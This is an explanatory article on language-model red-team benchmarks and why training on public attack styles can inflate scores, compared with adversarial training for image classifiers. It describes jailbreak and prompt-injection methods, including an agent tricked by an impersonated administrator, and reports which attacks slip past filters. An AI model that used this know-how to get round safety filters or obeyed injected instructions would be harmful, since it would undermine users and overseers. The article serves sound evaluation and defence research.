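# Red-team benchmarks whose attack style is easy to imitate and train against

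## How red-team benchmarks work and how an attack's form gets copied

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. A red-team benchmark is a repeatable test that attacks an AI system under set rules and measures how often the attacks succeed. Developers run these benchmarks to check whether a safeguard works, and buyers and regulators can use the scores to compare products. When the target is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, most attacks are ordinary text that anyone can read, reuse and imitate. A developer can use similar text to train the next model to withstand these attacks, so the model's benchmark score can improve faster than its security.

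A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, describes such attacks as "prompt manipulations designed to bypass safety controls". A prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants an instruction in content the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming message, to divert the model from its user's task. In one example from *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, the attacking model posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI agent running a vending-machine business to change a price.

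People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. An early edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, classified jailbreaking as "direct prompt injection". The software developer Simon Willison called this a misclassification. The distinction matters when building a test. In a jailbreak, the request itself is harmful, so a judge can see the harm in the answer. An injected instruction, such as one to change a price, may be innocent in itself and wrong only because of who gave it.

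### The parts of a benchmark

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the test formally in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. The attack applies a transformation *T* to a harmful request *p* that the model would normally refuse, producing the jailbreak prompt *T(p)*. The model *M* returns a response *r = M(T(p))*. A judge receives the pair *(r, p)* and returns true if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge does not see *T(p)*, because the transformed wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

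MLCommons runs its benchmark in the same order, and it also sends the target the same requests without an attack. The headline figure is the difference between the two results. For *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of five companies. They picked some of the questions from earlier datasets and had a language model generate the rest, which they screened by hand. With no attack, nine models answered 42% of the questions on average. The rate was 3% for illegal activities and 94% for a category about failing to disclose the use of AI. Without the baseline, a benchmark with many mild requests will therefore show high attack success even where the attack contributed nothing.

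The transformation *T* applies an attack style to a request. A style is the reusable form of an attack, such as role-play or encoding, and the wrapper is the text it puts around the request. The target may be a bare model or a model with input and output filters, and the two can score very differently.

Automatic judges make mistakes large enough to matter. Chu and colleagues had three people label 640 responses and compared automatic judges with the majority vote. Searching for stock phrases of consent or refusal gave the same label as the majority 76% of the time. A language model that gave a single verdict matched the majority 67% of the time, partly because it counted responses as successes when they merely restated the question. Asking the model three separate questions about each response raised agreement to 95%. Xu and colleagues found that the success rate measured by one simple yes-or-no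 judge differed from the human figure by 11.66 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences that benchmarks report between systems.

The last element is the attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of tries. The definition of a try varies. One attack in *JailbreakRadar* leaves the question alone and changes only the settings that control how the model picks its words. Chu and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question for this attack and counted the question as broken if any response was harmful. The attack's 68% success rate is therefore the share of questions broken within 50 tries, and the rate per response would be lower.

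### Prompts, styles and search procedures

One way to reuse an attack is to copy a single prompt word for word. Chu and colleagues did this with the three prompts that had the most votes on a public website that collected jailbreaks. A copied prompt is the easiest kind of attack to block, because a filter only has to recognise one text.

The style of an attack prompt is more useful than the prompt itself, because a reader who has seen one role-play jailbreak can write another with a different character and setting and almost no sentences in common.

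A search procedure is a program that produces prompts. In PAIR, a well-known example, one language model proposes a jailbreak, a second scores the target's response, and the first revises its proposal based on the score. *GPT-Red* goes further and trains the attacking model. In the vending-machine case, the attacker tried many messages in simulation before it settled on one. Copying a procedure takes less engineering work than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to turn attack papers into runnable code, with an auditing step that compares the code with the paper until every component is there. But a defender who copies a procedure can keep producing new prompts with it, even after training on last month's output.

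Xu and colleagues sort published jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism. They also rate each attack's diversity by how many prompt variants it yields for one goal, with fewer than 10 rated low, 10 to 100 medium, and more than 100 high.

| Type | How the attack works | Diversity of its prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | People devise a framing or a persuasive device that makes the request look legitimate | Low to medium |
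| Template | A program mutates a stock of complete, ready-made prompts | Medium |
| Flaw | The attack uses a known weak spot, such as poorly covered languages or ciphers | Low |
| Shuffle | Small edits to the surface of the text, such as reordering | Low to medium |
| Log-probability | A program searches with the help of the model's internal signals or output scores | Low to medium |
| Language model | Another model writes and refines the prompts | High |
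| Multi-round | The attacker steers the model over several turns of conversation | Mostly high |

The first four rows are mainly attack styles, though template attacks add a search to a style. The last three are search procedures or depend on one, and they include every row with high diversity.

### Why a style is cheap to copy

Anyone can learn an attack's style by reading it, without special tools, and can use it without privileged access. MLCommons says single-turn jailbreaks need "only the public prompt interface", and no knowledge of the model's weights or training data. Chu and colleagues recorded a running time of zero for most human-written and encoding attacks. GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients (the signals that normally guide its training), took an average of 2,162 minutes, or about 36 hours, to work through the same 160 questions. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens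 (the word fragments that models process) each attack used on one small model and found a similar spread. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task used about 900 tokens, while the search that used the most took 444,000.

A style can also be combined with many requests. Ten styles and 200 requests make 2,000 prompts, and an eleventh style adds 200 more. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) combined seed requests with strategies extracted from two public collections to produce 114,912 prompts, and kept 24,220 of the higher-scoring ones as data for fine-tuning (further training of existing models).

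Given one example of an attack and an instruction to vary it, a language model will write hundreds of versions with new characters, settings and tones. This helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A developer who reads about an attack style can have a training set for it the same day, with a refusal as the correct response to every harmful request.

### From publication to training target

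Copying an attack's form starts with a paper or post that describes the attack and usually includes examples or code. Fang and colleagues cite a count of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks.

Benchmark builders then adopt the known attacks. The v0.5 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons deliberately uses "public (widely shared and known)" attacks. This is reasonable because ordinary users will try those first, but it also means every developer can see which attack styles the benchmark will test.

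Next, someone turns the styles into training data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes how this can be done. The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and generated several jailbreak versions of each, for instance by adding role-play or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. That left between 830 and 1,330 examples, a very small set for the field. They measured the result on other test sets, but a developer who trained on the same examples and then published a HarmBench score would be testing on the training data.

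Developers can use the data to fine-tune the model's weights so that it is likely to refuse prompts of this form. They can also use it to train a filter, a separate classifier that flags and blocks such prompts. Both methods improve the benchmark score, even if nobody intended to game it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a given improvement came about this way, because companies seldom publish their safety training data. Chu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. When OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version in February, the human-written prompts and most of the encoding attacks largely stopped working, while PAIR and two other search procedures remained fairly steady in their effectiveness. OpenAI did not explain why. Training on known attack styles would produce this pattern, but broader safety training might too.

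*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which are language models that screen prompts, on 1,300 published prompts and 145 that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the published prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The paper calls this consistent with severe overfitting, meaning that the guard had learned the particulars of the public sets. But the new prompts hid the harm in context, while the public ones were openly harmful, so some of the 57-point drop probably reflects harder prompts.

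### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark attacks a model with five styles, in equal numbers, and each succeeds 40% of the time. The developer trains the model on four of them, which cuts their success to 2% each, and the training has no effect on the fifth. (Whether that last assumption holds in practice is a question for experiment, and Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning of older models bears on it.)

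| | Styles 1 to 4 | Style 5 | Benchmark average | Best of the five for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After training on four styles | 2% | 40% | 9.6% | 40% |
| After training on all five | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The average in the second row is (4 × 2 + 40) / 5 = 9.6%, so by this measure the model has become four times as safe. But attackers don't choose styles at random, and one who uses the fifth still succeeds 40% of the time. If an attacker tries all five styles on every request, and the outcomes are independent, the model resists every attempt on 0.98⁴ × 0.6, or 55%, of requests, and the other 45% get through.

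Training on the fifth style removes the gap and brings the benchmark result to 2%. That figure is correct for the five styles, but it doesn't measure performance against a sixth, where the model may be as weak as it was at the start.

### Are simple forms easier to defend against?

Chu and colleagues ran the broadest test, trying 17 jailbreaks against nine models. They then repeated the runs for all but the sampling-settings attack with eight defences in place, first singly and then all together. They group the attacks into six families. The "heuristic" family uses automated search to mutate jailbreak prompts written by people (the seeds). The table gives average success rates for a selection. Prompt-Guard, which has its own column, is a small classifier from Meta that screens incoming prompts.

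| Attack | Family | Starts from human-written jailbreaks | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Human-written | It is one | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Heuristic | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Heuristic | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Heuristic | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuned attacker | Yes | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | Obfuscation | No | 16% | 16% | 2% |
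| GCG | Feedback | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| PAIR | Feedback | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Feedback | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |

LAA had the highest success rate of the 17 attacks, and a single small filter reduced it to zero. PAIR and TAP had lower success rates to begin with, and the filter barely changed them. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the seeds. Prompts derived from a handful of famous jailbreaks resemble one another and look unlike anything an ordinary user types, so a classifier can learn them as a group. They advise researchers to give seed-based attacks lower priority.

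Some developers may already have trained their models against known jailbreaks. In the undefended tests, Llama 3 answered 39% of the plain questions but none of the same questions inside the AIM wrapper. Chu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models had learned to reject certain known wrappers whatever the question.

The defences catch attacks with distinctive text, whether or not the attacks are simple. Base64, a standard text encoding, is about as simple as an attack can be. Prompt-Guard missed it completely, but other filters in the set stopped it. GCG uses a compute-intensive search, but its output is a string of near-gibberish, and a filter that flags improbable text cut its success rate from 57% to 9%. PAIR and TAP are harder to filter because their prompts are fluent and differ from one request to the next.

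There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The comparison measured how many attacks got past the defences but not how many harmless prompts they blocked, and eight filters in a row could well block many. The models answered 42% of the questions with no attack at all, so some of the attacks that still succeed in the last column may involve mild questions that needed no jailbreak. None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed against the defence it faced. The models are also old. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that two of four leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attack it ran.

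Xu and colleagues similarly observe that most jailbreaks still rely on human-guided strategies, which tend to yield prompts that "recycle fixed patterns and repetitive structures" and are therefore easier to detect. They base this on their taxonomy, not on a detection experiment, but their defence tests partly support it. They put LlamaGuard, another filter from Meta, in front of two models and measured how much of each attack's success it removed. Against LAA, which they list as LLM-Adaptive, it removed 99% on one model and 100% on the other. Against PAIR, it removed 25% on the first model and nothing on the second.

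The remark does not hold for ReNeLLM, which the same tests classed as a strategy attack because people devised the framing and a language model rewrites each request to fit it. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks, 66.6% across ten models, and it reached 79.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 5% for LLM-Adaptive. LlamaGuard removed 59% of its success on one model and 27% on the other. An attack form that people invented and anyone can describe in a sentence may therefore remain effective for some time, probably because the rewriting gives each prompt different wording.

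## How adversarial examples in images differ

Researchers were attacking image classifiers and training them on the attacks before there were chatbots to jailbreak. An adversarial example is an input, traditionally an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which made the classifier GoogLeNet label it differently.

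Developers of image classifiers have also mistaken resistance to a known attack for security. But the standard image attacks are short algorithms that anyone can rerun on a new model, while many jailbreaks are fixed pieces of text. This difference affects what a benchmark can measure and what a developer gains by training on a published attack.

### The attacks and the training objective

The attacker adds a perturbation *δ* to an image *x*, changing each pixel value by at most *ε*. This limit is written ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*, where ‖*δ*‖∞ is the size of the largest single change in *δ*. For small photographs, *ε* is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives *x* + *δ* a wrong label.

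Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work. Suppose a model multiplies *n* inputs by weights of average size *m* and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by *ε* in the harmful direction changes the total by *εmn*. For the same *ε*, the effect grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

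The method is the fast gradient sign attack, which takes one step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The loss *L* increases as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇ₓ*L* contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1. The attack therefore moves every pixel value the full distance *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss, and it requires one gradient computation.

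Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Here *t* is the step number and *α* is the step size. If a step moves a pixel value more than *ε* from the original, the projection Π resets it to the nearest allowed value. Attackers often start from a random point within the limit and repeat the run several times, because a single run can get stuck.

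Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*S* is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst allowed change to each image, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the loss low despite those changes. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation fools the model, whatever method produced it. The defense therefore aims to cover a whole set of attacks, whereas much earlier work defended against particular known ones.

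Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. Mądry and colleagues tested this approximation by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture had reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training against PGD gave partial protection and lowered accuracy on clean images.

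A bounded set also makes proof possible in small cases. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy under PGD was 97.66% at a limit of 0.1. An exact method from formal verification put the true figure at 96.7%, so the PGD result overstated the network's robustness by about one percentage point. At a limit of 0.3, the exact calculation was too large to finish.

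### An attack on a model with two inputs

In this invented example, a classifier multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means class A, the correct answer. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The attacker may change each input by up to *ε* = 0.2. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first input, which has a positive weight, and increases the second, which has a negative weight. The perturbation (−0.2, +0.2) changes the input to (0.1, 0.3) and lowers the score to −0.1. The gradient-sign attack is exact for a linear model like this one, so no other change within the limit lowers the score further.

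The developer then retrains the model, and the weights become (0.5, 1.5).

| Weights | Score with no attack | Score under the stored perturbation | Score when the attack is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The stored perturbation raises the retrained model's score from 0.3 to 0.5, so the defence would appear to work on a benchmark of saved perturbations. But rerunning the attack produces a new perturbation, (−0.2, −0.2), which brings the score back to −0.1, so the model is as weak as it was before.

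The model in the last row does resist. The worst score an attacker can force is the clean score minus *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Min-max training searches for weights like these. Training on the stored perturbation can stop at the weights in the second row, because the loss on that perturbation is already low.

Researchers can rerun a published algorithm on each new model to generate new perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues did this throughout training, using the current version of the model each time. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts is like a stored perturbation, which does not adapt to the model.

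### How image defences overfitted

Rerunning an attack after training is not a good test of robustness if the attack is weak. In the same 2014 experiments, training on one-step attacks cut a network's error rate on newly made attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But perturbations made for the untrained network still caused 19.6% errors on the trained one. If the rerun attack had found the worst case, it should have caused more errors than perturbations made for a different model.

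In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that a model trained on one-step attacks was still vulnerable to a slightly altered version of them. Other researchers had trained the model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under the original attack, an undefended model misclassified 69.6% of images and the trained model 26.6%, barely above the 22.0% that both misclassified with no attack. When they changed each image slightly at random before taking the same single step, the trained model's error rate rose to 64.8%.

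The model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing so that the one-step attack computes a poor perturbation. The second way requires only that the loss curve sharply near each image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The tests showed that it had happened. Perturbations made on the trained model were weak even against another, undefended model, where they caused 31.1% errors, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on the version without this training. Tramèr and colleagues related this to reward hacking, where a system scores highly on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

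Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it classified over 90% of images correctly under the attack used in training but 18.0% under PGD.

Wong and colleagues later found that one-step training could work, but that its success depended on small choices. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

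| Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks with no robustness scored as well as the others on clean images, so clean accuracy did not reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues named it "catastrophic overfitting" because accuracy under PGD fell abruptly to zero, even on the training images. They suggested that the failed versions of the training attack changed each pixel by the maximum allowed amount or not at all, so the network never trained on perturbations in between. If so, the variety of the training attacks mattered more than their strength.

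*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead argues that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a single gradient approximates the loss better over a shorter distance. The paper also shows that a random start helps less when the attacker can use larger perturbations. With perturbations of up to 16/255, one-step training with a random start kept 22.24% accuracy under PGD, while PGD training kept 30.65%.

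Developers have also trained models on perturbations made for other models. Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations from fixed, already trained models, so that the model in training could not weaken them. This helped against attackers who had no access to the finished model and had to reuse attacks made for other models. The worst such attack caused a 27.0% error rate on their best network, compared with 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 44.4% with no defence. But attackers who could compute gradients on the network itself did about as much damage as before.

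That network was the best of 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some of the submitted attacks. Another entry scored at least 53.6% on every attack but did not win, because the organisers ranked entries by their average. The average score on a jailbreak benchmark is misleading in the same way when one attack style out of five still works.

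Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had mostly tested them against iterative attacks, by then normal practice. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that followed the gradient failed even though successful perturbations existed. The three researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

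They fitted the attack to the way each defence disrupted the gradient. Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since cleaning barely alters an image, the attackers ran the step normally and then computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy dropped to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the one they broke partly. (Three of these figures leave out the adversarial training that the designers had proposed to add.)

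Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy at the usual limit. The other defence, which trained partly on stored perturbations from an earlier model, had 15% accuracy at half that limit.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or a larger distortion limit that doesn't raise the success rate. They noted that the list might miss some cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues reported in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun using the published list as a fixed test for defences to pass, although a defence can show none of the signs and still be masking its gradients.

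These failures were typical of the period. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Expert attackers can't examine every new defence by hand, so researchers automated part of the work. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as wrong if any of them succeeds. At least one of the four doesn't use gradients, which makes gradient masking less useful. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing them poorly. When its creators retested published defences, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported in almost every case.

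RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The organisers restrict which models can enter, to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks fail. They also anticipated that developers would adapt to the test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as possibly too high, and the project's guide invites submissions from anyone with a better attack. The leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known figure in separate columns, so a stronger attack can correct an old score.

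AutoAttack detects overfitting to one-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests "free" training, a low-compute method that updates the perturbation once per model update. Models trained this way had 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 0.00% at 16/255, where PGD-trained models had 22.29%.

AutoAttack is still the standard measure of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". *VanillaBench* (2026), which took its models from RobustBench, counted 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and 30 for ImageNet. The newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024, which suggests that competition has slowed.

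Carlini's website has an undated copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking, *Initial Query*, which he pasted into a test question for language models. A network from 2023 ranks first, with 93.27% accuracy on clean images and 71.07% under attack. Its developers added 50 million synthetic images to its training data. Its accuracy under attack is about 25 percentage points higher than the 45.8% that PGD training achieved in 2017, and the real gain is probably larger because the ranking uses AutoAttack, which is stronger than the earlier test. The network still misclassified 29% of the images under attack, including the 7% it misclassified without an attack.

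Progress on this narrow problem is slow, but outsiders can measure it. The AutoAttack code has been public for years, and it still finds errors in the best models because it computes new perturbations for each model.

### Five differences between images and language

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare older research on classifiers with current work on language models and argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

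| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed attacks | Any change of up to *ε* per pixel value | Any text, often over several turns |
| Search for an attack | Quick, using gradients | Slow, over separate words |
| Test of success | The correct label is known in advance | A judge must decide |
| People as attackers | Weaker than algorithms | Often stronger than algorithms |
| Form of the attack | Noise with no readable pattern | Often a style that a reader can copy |

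Researchers limit *δ*, the change to the image, so that the right answer stays the same. If an attacker replaced a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. With jailbreaks, a model should never produce certain content whatever the prompt, so Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit to set. Counting every prompt that leads to harmful text as a jailbreak doesn't work either, because a user could supply the text and ask the model to repeat it.

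A developer who trains an image classifier with PGD and tests it with AutoAttack uses the same agreed set of allowed perturbations for both, so the score measures how well the training covered that set. Nobody can list every jailbreak style for language models, so if a developer trains a model on ten public styles, a good score on those ten may be accurate but reveal little about how the model handles the rest.

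Searching for adversarial images takes little compute because pixel values vary smoothly and gradients show which way to change each one. Text is made of separate words with nothing in between. The attacker also needs a formula for "harmful", and usually substitutes a proxy, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting text search as "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

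Attacks on image classifiers can be much faster to compute than attacks on language models. GCG took about 36 hours over 160 questions, while Wong and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in about six minutes. In that time they attacked all 50,000 training images in each of 15 passes, for a total of 750,000 attacks. Much of the difference is because their network was tiny compared with a language model. Even so, developers of image classifiers can compute new attacks at every training step, while developers of language models have mostly trained on attacks they already know.

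Judging whether an attack succeeded is simpler for images than for text. The image's label was correct before the attack, and a change of 8/255 per pixel doesn't alter what the picture shows, so a different answer is an error. Judges of harmful text make mistakes, as Chu and colleagues measured. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters the model's output with a classifier that resembles the judge, it will block the responses the judge would have caught and let through those the judge would have missed. The measured success rate can then be close to zero while harmful responses still reach users. People make mistakes too, because someone without expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

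People are bad at attacking image classifiers by hand because nobody can work out tiny changes to 3,072 pixel values by eye. Against language models, however, Rando and colleagues report that manual attacks "still outperform automated methods" at finding the worst inputs. Many successful attacks depend on a persona, a gradual conversation or a persuasive appeal, which are hard to express as an optimisation target. The evidence they cite for the human advantage is from 2024, and automated attackers built from language models have improved since, so that advantage may have narrowed.

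People also learn very little from looking at an image perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the best perturbation for making a simple model confuse handwritten 3s and 7s, and observed that a person would not readily recognise it as having anything to do with the two digits. An attacker has to run the algorithm again for a second image, whereas someone who has read a role-play jailbreak can write another without running an algorithm.

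A language model trained against attacks in a readable style can learn to refuse any prompt that looks like them. Image perturbations don't offer that shortcut, but a classifier trained against a one-step attack can learn to make its gradients less useful to the attack. Either response lowers the measured success rate without removing the weakness. Running a stronger attack algorithm exposes the weakness in the classifier, but exposing it in the language model requires someone to think of a different style or run a search that finds one.

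### Where the contrast weakens

Robustness in image classifiers also depends on what the developers trained against. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on perturbations with a per-pixel cap gives limited protection against attacks constrained in another way, such as by the total change across the image. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a per-pixel cap of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that. The network still resisted a good deal of total change, so the protection partly carried over. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even formal guarantees for one class of perturbation don't extend to attackers that the training left out.

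An image classifier that scores well on RobustBench is robust to one family of attacks, much as a language model might be robust to role-play. The main difference is that RobustBench defines its family exactly, by a limit, *ε*, on how much an attack can change the image. This limit was always a proxy for real attacks, and Rando and colleagues describe robustness within it as necessary for real security but not sufficient. A real attacker has no reason to stay within *ε* and could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object.

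Some attacks on language models resemble the image attacks. GCG adds a gibberish suffix to a request, and no reader could imitate that suffix by hand. An attacker who has a new model's weights can rerun the search on that model. But the suffixes have a recognisable form, and a filter for improbable text usually catches them. An image perturbation is harder to detect this way because it has to stay within the limit on its size.

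Search procedures that write fluent text, such as PAIR, further reduce the difference between text and image benchmarks, because an attacker can rerun them on each new model without access to its gradients. A benchmark that publishes PAIR and runs it on every system is closer to AutoAttack than to a fixed attack set. But it lacks AutoAttack's agreed set of allowed attacks, so a failed search is weaker evidence that no successful attack exists.

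Prompt injection is also closer to the image case in one respect, because the attacker usually wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and the tester can check directly whether it happened. But the injected text can vary as widely as the text of a jailbreak.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks might be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, so it needs the right answer in every context, whereas a language model that must never explain how to build a bomb could in principle always refuse. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

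Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for average attacks but say that worst-case security has "barely improved". Nobody has a reliable way to find the worst case for a language model, so nobody can measure its improvement with much precision, which weakens both their claim and the objection. FAR.AI's report that two leading models withstood every attack it ran is evidence of improvement against a serious attacker, but a better attacker might still succeed. Companies also update their models and filters without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be attacking a different system.

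They recommend separating two kinds of research. Showing that a deployed system can cause serious harm is useful even when "harm" has no exact definition. For measuring scientific progress, they suggest narrow problems with formal rules, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. Such a benchmark would have some of the advantages of image benchmarks, because anyone could rerun a strong search within the same limits on every new model. But real attackers would have no reason to limit themselves to the prefix, and researchers have mostly chosen to study attackers without limits.

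## The case for fixed, public attack sets

Researchers have no agreed limit for attacks on language models like *ε*, the bound on how much an attack may change an image, but they can agree on a list of attacks and run it on every model. If they publish the requests, prompts and code, other groups can repeat the test and compare results, and outsiders can check a company's claim without its help. Buyers and regulators can also use a public list as a minimum requirement. Malicious users are likely to start with attacks that anyone can look up, so a model that fails against them is not ready for deployment, even if its other scores are good.

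Some benchmarks send every model the same prompts. Others fix the harmful requests and the attack procedures, but use those procedures to generate new prompts for each model.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Early jailbreak results were hard to compare because each group built its own test. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated red teaming. When the judge searched for stock phrases, even changing the length of the model's response could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, and researchers had never agreed on a length.

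HarmBench limits every response to 512 tokens. Its judge counts an attack as successful if the target model carries out the requested harmful behaviour or clearly tries to. The judge is an open model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, and its verdicts matched human labels 93% of the time. At release they ran 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models. The methods ranged from human-written jailbreak templates, which every model received unchanged, to search procedures such as GCG and PAIR.

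Of the 510 behaviours, 100 are for development and 410 are for the test. Developers may not tune a defence on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. They also may not use the test judge during development, but they can use a second judge built on a different base model.

But the rules let developers train on the attack methods, as Mazeika and colleagues themselves did when they trained a model against GCG. A developer could train on all 18 methods, using only the development requests, and still report a valid score. That score would show how well the model handles unfamiliar requests in familiar attack styles.

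In the first round of tests, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, AutoDAN succeeded 0.5% of the time and GCG 32.5%, so a developer who had tried only AutoDAN would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. Mazeika and colleagues mostly limited the comparison to defences trained into the model itself, because they argued that a standard set of attacks can test those reasonably well, whereas filters need attacks designed for each one. The comparison still included some filters, because outsiders couldn't switch off the ones on Claude and Gemini.

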